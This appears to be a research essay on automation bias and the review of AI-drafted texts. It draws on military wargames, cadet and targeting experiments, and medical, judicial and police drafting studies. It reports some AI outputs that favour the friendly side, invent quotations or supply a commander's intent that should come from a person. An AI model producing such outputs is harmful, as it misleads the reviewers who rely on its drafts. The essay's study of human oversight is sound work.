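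In an ordinary headquarters, each refinement to the plan means changing timelines, tasks and matrices. They also report that the brigade used AI to keep these consistent. If software does most of that work, the draft is a weaker default, and a commander may become more willing to move the limit of advance at 0200. She would then have to trust the software to make the change everywhere, and it might leave a mistake such as a phase line in reverse order.

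Bell, another officer with experience of AI in a training fight, told Breaking Defense (2026) that his brigade could issue a warning order, the early notice that lets battalions start preparing, less than half an hour after receiving the division's order. The time saved went into war gaming, and battalions had their defensive orders ready 72 hours ahead. They used the time to refine and rehearse, and their defence held. Speed and a successful defence don't show what changed between the first draft of those orders and the last, though someone may well have improved them.

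Faster drafting does not always leave more time for review, because the drafts can get longer. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an exercise in which intelligence and executive summaries written with a language model averaged 20 pages, when in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. The summaries also included an updated commander's intent, which at brigade level is supposed to come from the commander. By the third day, the staff was feeding the model's own summaries back into it for reference, so a mistake missed in one summary could carry over into later ones.

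*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), written by instructors and students who took part, describes a war game on 12 November 2025 at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in which students repeatedly corrected an AI model. Two groups of 16 officers entered their moves in a matrix, and an AI agent worked out the result of each turn in 800 to 1,200 words. The officers then met for 60 to 90 seconds to question and correct it. They completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand managed two at most.

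Several of the corrections went the same way, which suggests that the model makes the staff's own plan look safer than it is. Officers raised the enemy's lethality where the model had underestimated its missile salvos, and they corrected loss estimates that were too optimistic. They also stopped logistics units from moving without orders. Earlier versions of the tool had favoured the friendly side outright. An officer reading only one result might take each of these for a stray error. A count of the corrections and their direction would have shown how strong the tendency was and how much of it remained after review.

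On the sixth turn, the software also identified a serious fuel shortage at a staging base that the students planning supplies had not noticed. An officer who overruled the software out of habit would have dismissed that warning, so one afternoon's game provided examples both for and against deferring to it.

It is hard to judge how thorough the meetings were. To read 1,200 words in 90 seconds, an officer would have to read 800 words a minute, about three times a normal pace. But a whole turn took 15 to 25 minutes, so the officers may have read the results before they met. Some could also have divided the text between them.

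Students disagreed with the AI more openly in an intelligence exercise at the same college. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a student group with no intelligence officer that used Claude to work out which of five courses of action an enemy was following. After 40 scripted reports, Claude put the probability of an envelopment at Lop Buri at 60 to 65 per cent and that of an attack through Tak Fa at 30 to 35 per cent. The students gave more weight than Claude did to heavy bridging equipment on the route to Tak Fa, which an enemy would be unlikely to bring for a diversion. They challenged Claude to justify its assertions, then let it keep its own weighting so that they would have a contrary view to test against.

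In this exercise, unlike at the Marine college, people working outside their specialty argued with the model. It may have helped that Claude reported its evidence piece by piece, which gave the students something specific to dispute. It may also have helped that they were judging an assessment over many rounds and had no order to approve. Noll and McConnell do not report which side was right, so we can't tell whether the students were wise to resist.

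### Trials that could have kept the drafts

Formal research programmes can save every draft and edit more easily than a brigade in the field. The Army's COA-GPT has included human reviewers from the start. In the original paper, *COA-GPT* (2024), the program drew a course of action on a map with a short mission summary, a person sent back comments, and the program revised the plan. But the researchers fixed the comments in advance to keep the comparison consistent. The first told the program to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second told it to use only the scout unit to control a specific bridge and to split the remaining ground forces between two artillery positions.

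Every plan that received human input got those same two instructions, whatever it contained. The design shows how the program responds to a correction, but not which corrections an officer would make, whether she would notice a weak plan, or how much of the draft she would keep.

The trial with soldiers at Project Convergence in July 2026 could have answered those questions, but the U.S. Army published its account on 24 July, five days before the event ended and too early to include results. The laboratory says it has run regular experiments with soldiers for more than four years, and it may hold records of what the soldiers accepted and changed.

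The Air Force's trials have moved from single tools to chains of them. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the service linked software that identifies objects, software that matches them with available weapons and other capabilities, and software that produces courses of action. One captain said a tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they finished five or six. If they did so in the same hour, each tasking got ten to twelve minutes, including any checking. If the first program misidentifies an object, that object reaches the battle manager in a finished course of action, two steps after the mistake. Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way.

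Another DASH, with a crew led by a Space Force officer, came closest to the comparison that a headquarters would need. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the crew did baseline runs and then runs with the companies' tools, while Air Force Research Laboratory software measured each run and showed the results to operators and developers immediately. The laboratory's own specialists also studied how the operators worked. If the software kept both the recommendations and the final decisions, the laboratory could already work out how often battle managers accepted a draft, what they changed and whether the changes helped. The Air Force's article reports that the tools freed up operators' attention, but gives no figures on acceptance, changes or their effects.

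## Do soldiers and officers defer to machine advice?

Exercises show that officers sometimes cling to a machine's plan and sometimes ignore it, but not how often they do either. Researchers have measured this in simpler tasks, where soldiers, cadets or officers judged one piece of machine advice at a time. These experiments mostly found little sign that military personnel defer to a machine until their approval is little more than a rubber stamp, and some found the opposite. Shereshevsky (2026) observes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that legal and ethical scholars often assume people will defer this much to targeting systems.

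### Friend or foe in ten seconds

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy for future officers, with 702 civilians from nine countries who had attended university. All participants were 25 or younger, except for a few cadets aged 26. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

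In each round, participants first gave an answer. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether participants were told that its source had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the AI advice given in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 per cent. Civilians did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 per cent.

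Those percentages understate the effect of wrong advice because they include trials in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. The advice was wrong in about half of the trials. In those trials, the cadets made 20 errors in roughly 258 trials, or about 8 per cent, and the civilians made 143 in roughly 796, or 18 per cent. The researchers' statistical model, which covers only trials with wrong advice, gives 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, but nearly all of the difference from the original percentages comes from leaving out the trials with right advice.

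| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice (estimated) | 8% | 18% |
| The same share after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
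| As a share of trials with right advice (estimated) | 89% | 90% |

The cadets' lower rate is good evidence against the common fear, at least for this task. In the model, their odds of following wrong advice were about 61 per cent lower than the civilians', though the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide (19 to 81 per cent lower).

### What counts as rejecting advice

Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion" in 44 to 45 per cent of trials in both groups, and conclude that people were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. They describe counting only trials where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals almost certainly include trials where the person already agreed with the AI. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with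 AI advice of any kind for the 236 cadets and 1,560 for the civilians. The paper reports 516 and 1,592. Because the advice was right half the time at random, it would have contradicted only about half of the first answers.

The last row of the table shows that when the advice was right, cadets kept their first answer about nine times in ten. Most of them can't have been rejecting the advice, because they had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly and so would usually have given the right answer before the AI did. Relative AI reliance, which covers only people whose first answer was wrong, would be a better measure, but the published counts don't separate those people out. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

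This also weakens the finding that cadets were as averse as civilians. Civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, about chance, so many more of them needed correcting. If cadets needed less help and still switched to right advice about as often, then cadets who were wrong probably accepted it more readily than civilians who were wrong.

The same problem affects the figures for wrong advice, because advice can't switch someone to a wrong answer they have already given. If the practice scores carried over to the timed rounds, wrong advice would have changed about 10 per cent of the cadets' right answers and 35 per cent of the civilians'. These estimates are rough, since the timed rounds were harder than the practice, but they widen the gap between the two groups.

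Rejecting machine advice can be as deadly as deferring to it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' results. Cadets did know more about AI than civilians, and were less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than humans. But the study compared them only with civilians, not with cadets who lacked the training. In the statistical model, only being a cadet predicted who followed wrong advice. Knowledge of AI, practice scores and attitudes to AI did not. Cadets might differ from civilians in many other ways, including how seriously they take a task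 set by their own academy. The civilians were also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT made such advice familiar, while the cadets were surveyed in 2025.

The course director invited cadets to complete the survey for a small bonus in course marks, but only 45 per cent did. None of the cadets had yet commanded a unit, and Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

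Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the source of the advice had been thoroughly tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent of the time). Whether the source was a person or an AI made little difference. (The paper's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the ratio is safer to use than the percentages.) Caring about testing is reasonable, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong whichever description the cadets heard. Headquarters could run into the same difficulty, because a certificate that a drafting program passed its tests is a reason to trust its drafts in general but can't show that this morning's fuel figure is up to date.

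The 702 civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries by Horowitz and Kahn (2024). Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people who know almost nothing about AI would distrust it most, that people with a little knowledge would rely on it too much, and that the bias would level off as knowledge grew. Kahn and colleagues report that the results roughly followed that pattern, and they place the cadets further along the curve. If officers follow the same pattern, a staff that has just finished a one-day course on its new software might be the most likely to rely on it too much. But the cadet study gives this idea little support, because knowledge of AI didn't predict errors there.

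Having to answer first doesn't always protect people from deferring to a machine. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), in discussing trust in decisions to kill, cites work by Holbrook and colleagues (2024) in which civilians reversed their own threat judgements because of random machine advice. The cadets' results therefore don't show that people in general can resist a machine that disagrees with them, even when a life is at stake.

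### Strikes proposed by people and by software

The largest study of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study ran two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. When participants received more explanation of the system's recommendations, they were less averse to them and evaluated them more thoughtfully.

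Shereshevsky, a law lecturer in Haifa, describes what appears to be the same study, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but the gap disappeared when they saw more detailed information. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project page, treated the outcome as an open question, mentioning that people might defer to AI because it seems objective or might prefer human analysts. The result is more useful because the participants were serving a military that reportedly uses such systems.

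Shereshevsky writes that they found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns that a single study has clear limits. One limit is that comparing responses to human and machine proposals shows which source people prefer, but not whether they scrutinise either one enough. Suppose people approve 90 of every 100 strikes that officers propose and 80 of every 100 that software proposes, and only 60 in each group are sound. They would show an aversion to software, but would still approve at least 20 unsound machine proposals in every 100. We would need to know which proposals deserved approval to judge whether the lower approval rate was a mistake or a virtue.

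The extra detail may have closed the gap by letting people judge the machine's proposal on its merits, as the abstract suggests, or by making it more persuasive whether or not it was right. The first explanation supports using systems that show their evidence, but an AI draft of an order also comes with plenty of detail, some of which the software may have made up.

Even strong scepticism about each proposal may not limit the software's overall influence. Shereshevsky, in an argument developed with Yuval Shany that he presents as theoretical, imagines a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If commanders rejected half of the AI system's targets, they would still approve 9,125, against at most 100 from the human process. Similarly, a headquarters that rejects a larger share of its software's drafts than of its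 officers' drafts could still end up issuing mostly the software's orders.

### Officers who want a human in control

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges about what kind of AI they trust. He used a conjoint survey, which randomly varies several features of something and measures how each one changes people's answers. The officers imagined a large war against an equal opponent in which the Army used a new AI system. The descriptions varied the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilian and military lives at stake, and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust in each version, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

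Officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control between human and machine. One officer wrote, "I distrust autonomous systems that lack human oversight." But officers also trusted fully manual systems less than those with shared control, so they weren't simply hostile to automation. Trust rose from 0.59 at the lowest level of precision to 0.70 at the highest. Risk to civilians mattered most, and trust fell to 0.47 when that risk was greatest.

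These officers are much closer to real commanders than the cadets, but the survey recorded only what they said about hypothetical systems and never gave them advice to follow or reject. An officer may sincerely report distrusting AI in a questionnaire and still accept its draft at 0200. The results may even point towards deference in a headquarters. An order that software drafts and a commander signs is a form of shared control, the arrangement the officers trusted most. Her right to change the draft could therefore make her more willing to accept it, even before she changes anything.

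### Labels that made no difference

The Australian Army funded an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker et al. had the cadets act as gunners with a remote weapon, covering colleagues 500 metres away. In each of 12 short clips, a person appeared carrying a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone or camera, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips showed correct or incorrect labels in the style of vision AI, software that draws a box around an object on a screen and names it.

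The first 54 cadets did about equally well regardless of the labels. The researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed help, so they darkened and blurred it for the next 27.

| Footage | Correct decisions with right labels | With no labels | With wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Darkened and blurred | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The report attributes these figures to one of its two sets of clips, but they average to the results for both.) The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round, although cadets reported being affected by them more often in the blurred round. In that round, the apparent advantage of wrong labels over right ones was three decisions out of about 108 for each kind of label. A study of this size could easily miss a real effect of ten percentage points.

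The cadets did need help with some decisions. People often shot a person holding a harmless, oddly shaped camera. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision in clear footage was 94 per cent when the person carried a rifle and 32 per cent when the person carried the camera, with wrong labels on the screen in both cases. Correcting the labels had no measurable effect there either. Cadets also felt confident even when their decisions were wrong.

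In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer two explanations. They had told participants beforehand that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People may also prefer what they can see for themselves. The second explanation matters most for commanders, who can't check a drafted fuel figure by looking at the fuel the way a gunner can check a label by looking at the object in someone's hand.

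### From one answer to a whole order

The cadets at West Point resisted wrong advice partly because they rarely changed their first answer. By the estimates above, they kept it in about 89 per cent of trials when the advice was right and about 92 per cent when it was wrong. This habit protected them because the first answer was their own. In an AI-drafted order, the software gives the first answer, so a commander with the same habit would leave the line at 60 kilometres and fail to correct the software's mistake.

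A commander would probably hold on to an AI draft less firmly than to her own judgement. But the draft is also the default. The machine's advice never was in these experiments, because the cadets had to confirm an answer in every round and the Israeli participants had to approve each strike.

A comparison with the Wharton experiments suggests that people may defer to advice much more when they can see it before settling on their own answer. Participants in those experiments who consulted a chatbot that was wrong followed it about four times in five, while the civilians in the aircraft task followed wrong advice less than one time in five. Cadet training can't explain the difference, because neither group had it. But the civilians had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the Wharton participants could ask the chatbot first. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differed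 and the Wharton participants chose when to consult the AI. Still, a commander who opens a finished draft before working out her own plan is closer to the Wharton participants than to the cadets.

The Israeli experiments come nearer to the commander's position, because people made their decisions with someone else's proposal already in front of them. But each decision was a single approval or refusal of one strike. An order contains hundreds of details, so even a low error rate on each can leave a high chance of an error somewhere in the order. If a draft had three wrong details and the commander let each one through at the cadets' adjusted rate of 8.3 per cent, the chance that at least one would remain is 23 per cent. With ten wrong details, it is 58 per cent.

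Even that is optimistic, because it assumes she forms her own view of every detail first, as the cadets did with each aircraft, and most details are harder to check than the shape of a tail. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their design couldn't measure omission errors, so the cadets' good results don't show whether a commander would notice the missing bridge warning or avoid Talbert's triage trap.

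The aversion that the Israeli study found may also be weaker when an order reaches a commander through her staff. Personnel were warier of a proposal when they knew it came from software, but a commander usually gets an order from her operations officer, who may have generated it with AI, corrected some paragraphs and put his section's name on it. If she takes it for staff work, the Israeli result suggests she would be more willing to approve it, and she would have no reason to look for the kinds of mistakes that software makes.

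That aversion was also strongest where many civilians might die, and the officers in Lushenko's study were least trusting when the risk to civilians was greatest. Most of an order doesn't deal with decisions like these, so a commander may question a strike near a village but accept the fuel table without checking it.

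## How much of an AI-drafted text survives review in other professions?

No public dataset pairs AI-drafted orders with the versions that commanders signed. Medicine comes closest. Hospitals use language models to draft visit notes and replies to patients, a clinician approves each text, and the records system often keeps both the draft and the final version. Hospitals and vendors share little of this material. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) created an artificial collection of doctors' edits for *Actionable Feedback* because no real one was public. Judges and police officers also sign texts that AI helped to write, but their records are much less complete.

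A reviewer first decides whether to use a draft, and then what to change in it. Suppose software drafts 100 replies to patients, all of equal length, and doctors discard 80 and keep 90 per cent of the words in the other 20. A researcher who looked only at the used drafts would report that 90 per cent of the text survived, but only 18 per cent of what the software wrote reached a patient.

### Doctors ignore most drafted replies

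When a patient messages a clinic through its online portal, the software drafts a reply, and the clinician can usually start from that draft or from an empty box. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York City used 19.4 per cent of the drafts. Use rose from 12 to 20 per cent after changes to the model's instructions. In *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, 27 clinicians used 1,327 of 7,605 drafts, or 17.5 per cent. Better instructions made their comments less negative, but they used fewer drafts. Use rose to 35.8 per cent once nurses joined, so who reviews the drafts may matter as much as their quality.

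A low rate doesn't always mean that clinicians rejected the drafts. The New York software wrote an answer to every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered. A rate that counted those messages would mostly measure how often a message needs no reply.

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found a much higher figure at a Dutch academic hospital. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians started 529 of their 919 replies (58 per cent) from the AI draft. In 302 of those 529, less than a tenth of the text matched the draft, perhaps because some clinicians had opened it by accident. At least a tenth matched in the other 227, a quarter of all replies.

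Departments that started from the draft more often did not always keep more of it. Oncologists at the hospital started from the draft in only 21 per cent of their replies, but they kept a tenth or more of it in 53 per cent of those. Gynaecologists started from it in 69 per cent of their replies and kept that much in 27 per cent of those. The share of all replies that kept at least a tenth of the draft was therefore about 11 per cent in oncology and 19 per cent in gynaecology, a much smaller gap than in how often the two departments started from it. In neurology the share was 60 per cent.

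Using the draft saved almost no time. Clinicians who kept a substantial part of it wrote for a median of 74 seconds, against 88 seconds for those starting without a draft, but they took 53 seconds rather than 34 to start writing, presumably because they were reading the draft. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, found the same pattern in California, where doctors with drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and wrote longer replies.

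### What stays in a draft that someone uses

The Dutch figures also show that survival shares can easily mislead. Among the 227 replies that kept a real part of the draft, the median word overlap was 86 per cent on one standard score and 51 per cent on another. The paper also reports that clinicians adjusted 18 per cent of words, but it calculates this from the difference in length between the draft and the reply, so a clinician who replaced every word with a different one would score zero. Replies written from an empty box still overlapped with the unused draft by 16 per cent on the first score. That is the baseline to subtract, but it may be too low for the other replies because it comes from messages where clinicians had turned the draft down.

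Software called an ambient scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 doctors in California who had volunteered to try one. In the 960 notes with usable data, the median share of words changed was 9.0 per cent, and doctors left 14.9 per cent of the notes unchanged. This measure counts additions as changes, so a doctor who keeps all 100 words of a draft and adds 25 has a score of 20 per cent.

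Emergency doctors deleted very little of an AI scribe's text but added a good deal to it. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 of the 63 doctors with access to a scribe used it, for 248 notes. They deleted 2,274 of its 44,589 words, so about 95 per cent survived. The median number of words deleted per note was zero, and the median added was 50.

Reviewers differ widely in how much of a draft they change, which an average doesn't show. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, compared 71,173 drafted sections with their final versions at another Californian health system, counting only medical terms and their everyday equivalents. Editing reduced the number of each by more than a quarter. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify, 28 cut their drafts very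 heavily, 175 edited moderately and left 5.5 per cent of sections unchanged, and four changed nothing in any section. Specialty did not explain the differences. In Taylor's pilot, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 per cent for one doctor to 69.3 per cent for another. How much of an AI draft survives review in a brigade could likewise depend more on the commander than on the software.

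Reviewers may leave much more unchanged when they don't have the option of writing from scratch. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each question went to three surgeons: one wrote an answer from scratch, one edited an AI draft, and one told the software what to change. Surgeons editing directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6 per cent), while those giving instructions changed 35.4 per cent, using an average of 2.6 instructions per edited answer.

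One surgeon kept a draft's instruction that patients wait one week before washing their hair, though he would have said two, because it was "not completely wrong". A commander who would have kept a larger reserve than the draft proposes might reason the same way and approve the smaller one, even though she noticed the difference.

The surgeons may not have lost much by this. Other surgeons, who did not know where the answers came from, rated the answers that began as AI drafts more accurate and more complete than the ones their colleagues wrote from scratch. They rated 7 and 5 of the draft-based answers harmful, against 14 of those written from scratch. The answers written from scratch were only about a quarter as long, which must have lowered their scores for completeness.

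Any figure for unchanged AI drafts also needs a human comparison. In *CXR-LLaVA*, which describes a model that writes chest X-ray reports, radiologists would have accepted without revision 51.3 per cent of the model's reports and 54.0 per cent of the original human ones. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, which used a much larger set, radiologists found 70.5 per cent of AI reports and 73.3 per cent of human reports acceptable. So a commander who changes half of her software's drafts may change her captains' drafts just as often. Few headquarters could check this, because nobody counts how often she rewrites her captains' drafts.

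### Edits that carry the reviewer's own knowledge

When doctors do edit, they mostly change substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 713 edits from 200 notes that doctors had altered. Forty per cent touched tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3 per cent symptoms and 27.3 per cent medication, while 7.2 per cent swapped medical and everyday wording. (An edit could fall into several groups.) In one example, a draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" and the clinician corrected it to 500 milligrams. The error is comparable to a wrong fuel figure, but a doctor can spot it because tablets aren't dosed by the pump, whereas 200,000 gallons looks normal even when the figure should be 150,000.

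Many edits add information rather than correct the software. Jeong and colleagues, several of whom worked for the scribe vendor Abridge, used another language model to help examine the assessment and plan sections of notes from 30,000 visits. They estimate that more than 45 per cent of the edited notes contained at least one change based on information the software never had, such as an unrecorded conversation. A low survival share can therefore occur even when the software used the available information well, because the reviewer knew more.

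Doctors also edit drafts to sound more or less certain. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians who replaced wording in AI-drafted notes added hedges more often than they removed them, for example by turning "due to" into "likely due to". The eye surgeons complained that drafts hedged too much, since patients who ask whether they can swim want to hear "no, not for the first month". Reviewers probably need to add hedges to an intelligence paragraph and remove them from a task to a battalion.

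Editing can also be wasted effort. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), supervising doctors reviewed notes prepared by human clinicians and by an AI system that interviews patients. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40 per cent of instances, and in half or more of the plans. An independent panel found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans after the edits. Many of the edits shortened the text, which helps the next reader but doesn't improve the treatment.

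### Replies that turn into the draft

These counts don't show what the doctors would have written without a draft. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, tested that at a Boston hospital with six cancer specialists and 100 invented patients. The doctors first answered messages in their own words, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Starting from a draft therefore moved the average length of the doctors' replies 93 per cent of the way to that of GPT-4's drafts (126 of the 135 words between them).

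When the researchers sorted the content of each reply into ten categories, the mix in the edited replies also resembled the drafts and differed clearly from what doctors wrote unaided. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the unaided replies. They less often included instructions to come in, urgently or otherwise, or an explanation of what the doctor would do next. The specialists could have added these when editing. The six doctors also rated the drafts for safety, 26 each, with some drafts rated twice. In 11 of the 156 ratings they saw a risk of severe harm and in one a risk of death, mostly because the draft was wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it.

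Agreement between the six doctors rose too, from very little in their own replies to a moderate level in the edited drafts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.10 for the content of their own replies and 0.52 for the edited drafts. Chen, Guevara and colleagues point out that the doctors may have adopted the software's assessment instead of using it to phrase their own. The simulation was small, and the doctors could not start from a blank reply in the second stage, but a commander given an AI draft is in the same position.

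A draft can change the writer's opinion as well as the text. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which about 1,500 people wrote a short piece on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set to favour one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a later survey. One of the Indian surgeons described something similar: "It changes our mindset." Few people hold firm views on whether social media is good for society, and officers may hold firmer ones about a river crossing. Still, a commander who spends half an hour polishing the software's case for course A could end up more convinced of it than when she started, and she would then defend it to her own staff.

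### Errors that go out signed

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) has the best direct count of missed errors. Twenty primary care doctors used AI drafts to answer simulated patients' messages, and four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35 and 45 per cent of the doctors sent each flawed draft unchanged.

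The figure is very different for speech recognition errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, a reduction of nearly nine tenths. A misheard word often produces nonsense that a reader will notice, whereas a language model that gets a fact wrong still writes a sensible sentence. The review also warns that omissions are especially hard to find.

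Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with a category already suggested. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestion was a category, not a drafted text, so the experiment tests a single judgement.

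Clinicians screen out some errors when they choose which drafts to use, before they edit anything. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), they used 132 of 1,570 drafts. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they discarded. The biggest differences were in obvious errors, such as using the wrong patient's name or answering only half the question. Some subtler errors, such as failing to send a patient for urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used, but this finding is weak because the gap of 1.1 percentage points amounts to one or two drafts out of 132.

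Measuring a catch rate also requires an agreed list of errors, and people don't agree on one unless the errors were planted. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes had drafted from the same 142 consultations. Between 28 and 97 per cent of the sampled notes had a verified failure, depending on the standard. When they changed only the AI reviewer's instructions, the share of suspected failures it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent.

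Taylor and colleagues had the doctors who saw the patients judge 356 drafts, and the doctors found an error with a risk of serious harm in 5.3 per cent of them. The study did not record whether the doctors then fixed these errors. If seriously flawed drafts were as likely as the rest to go unedited, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have entered patients' records unedited and with a serious error. Doctors presumably correct the errors they notice, so the real number may be lower. But a doctor could also edit a note and leave the serious error in it.

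### Judges and police officers

In October 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley published letters from two American federal judges explaining how they had issued flawed rulings that summer. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in drafting a restraining order that misstated the law and the parties. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research on an opinion that contained invented quotations. Both judges said the documents had gone out before the usual checks in their chambers.

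By the judges' account, the review had not taken place in these cases, so they don't measure how well judges review AI drafts. They point to a third way for errors to survive, besides reviewers missing them or deciding to let them pass. A document that looks finished can enter the system while everyone assumes that someone has checked it. Lawyers in the two cases then found the mistakes, a check that headquarters lack.

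Police are adopting AI drafting, but it is hard to measure how much of the draft survives an officer's review. Draft One, a program from the body-camera maker Axon, turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, reported in July 2025 that the program does not keep the original draft, so neither a defence lawyer nor a researcher can tell which sentences the officer wrote. California passed a law that autumn requiring police to keep the first draft for as long as the report, so it may soon be possible to calculate the share that survives there. *No Man's Hand* (Adams and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that officers using Draft One finished their reports no faster.

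### The figures side by side

The table omits the courts and the police because they have published no figures for it. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Setting | Drafts used at all | Used drafts left unchanged | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient messages, New York | 19% | – | – |
| Patient messages, 27 clinicians | 18%, then 36% with nurses | – | – |
| Patient messages, Netherlands | 58% opened, 25% kept a tenth or more | – | – |
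| Cataract questions, India | No empty box | 76% edited directly, 65% by instruction | – |
| Simulated messages, Biro and colleagues | Drafts supplied | 35–45% of flawed drafts | About a third |
| Visit notes, California | – | 15% | – |
| Emergency notes | 20 of 63 doctors | About 95% of words kept | – |
| Mammogram categories | Suggestions supplied | – | 20–46% |
| Speech-recognition notes | – | – | About 88% |

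The cataract row shows the percentages that surgeons did not edit by either method. The mammogram figures are the percentages of ratings that were correct when the suggestion was wrong, and the last figure assumes that both underlying percentages count the same thing.

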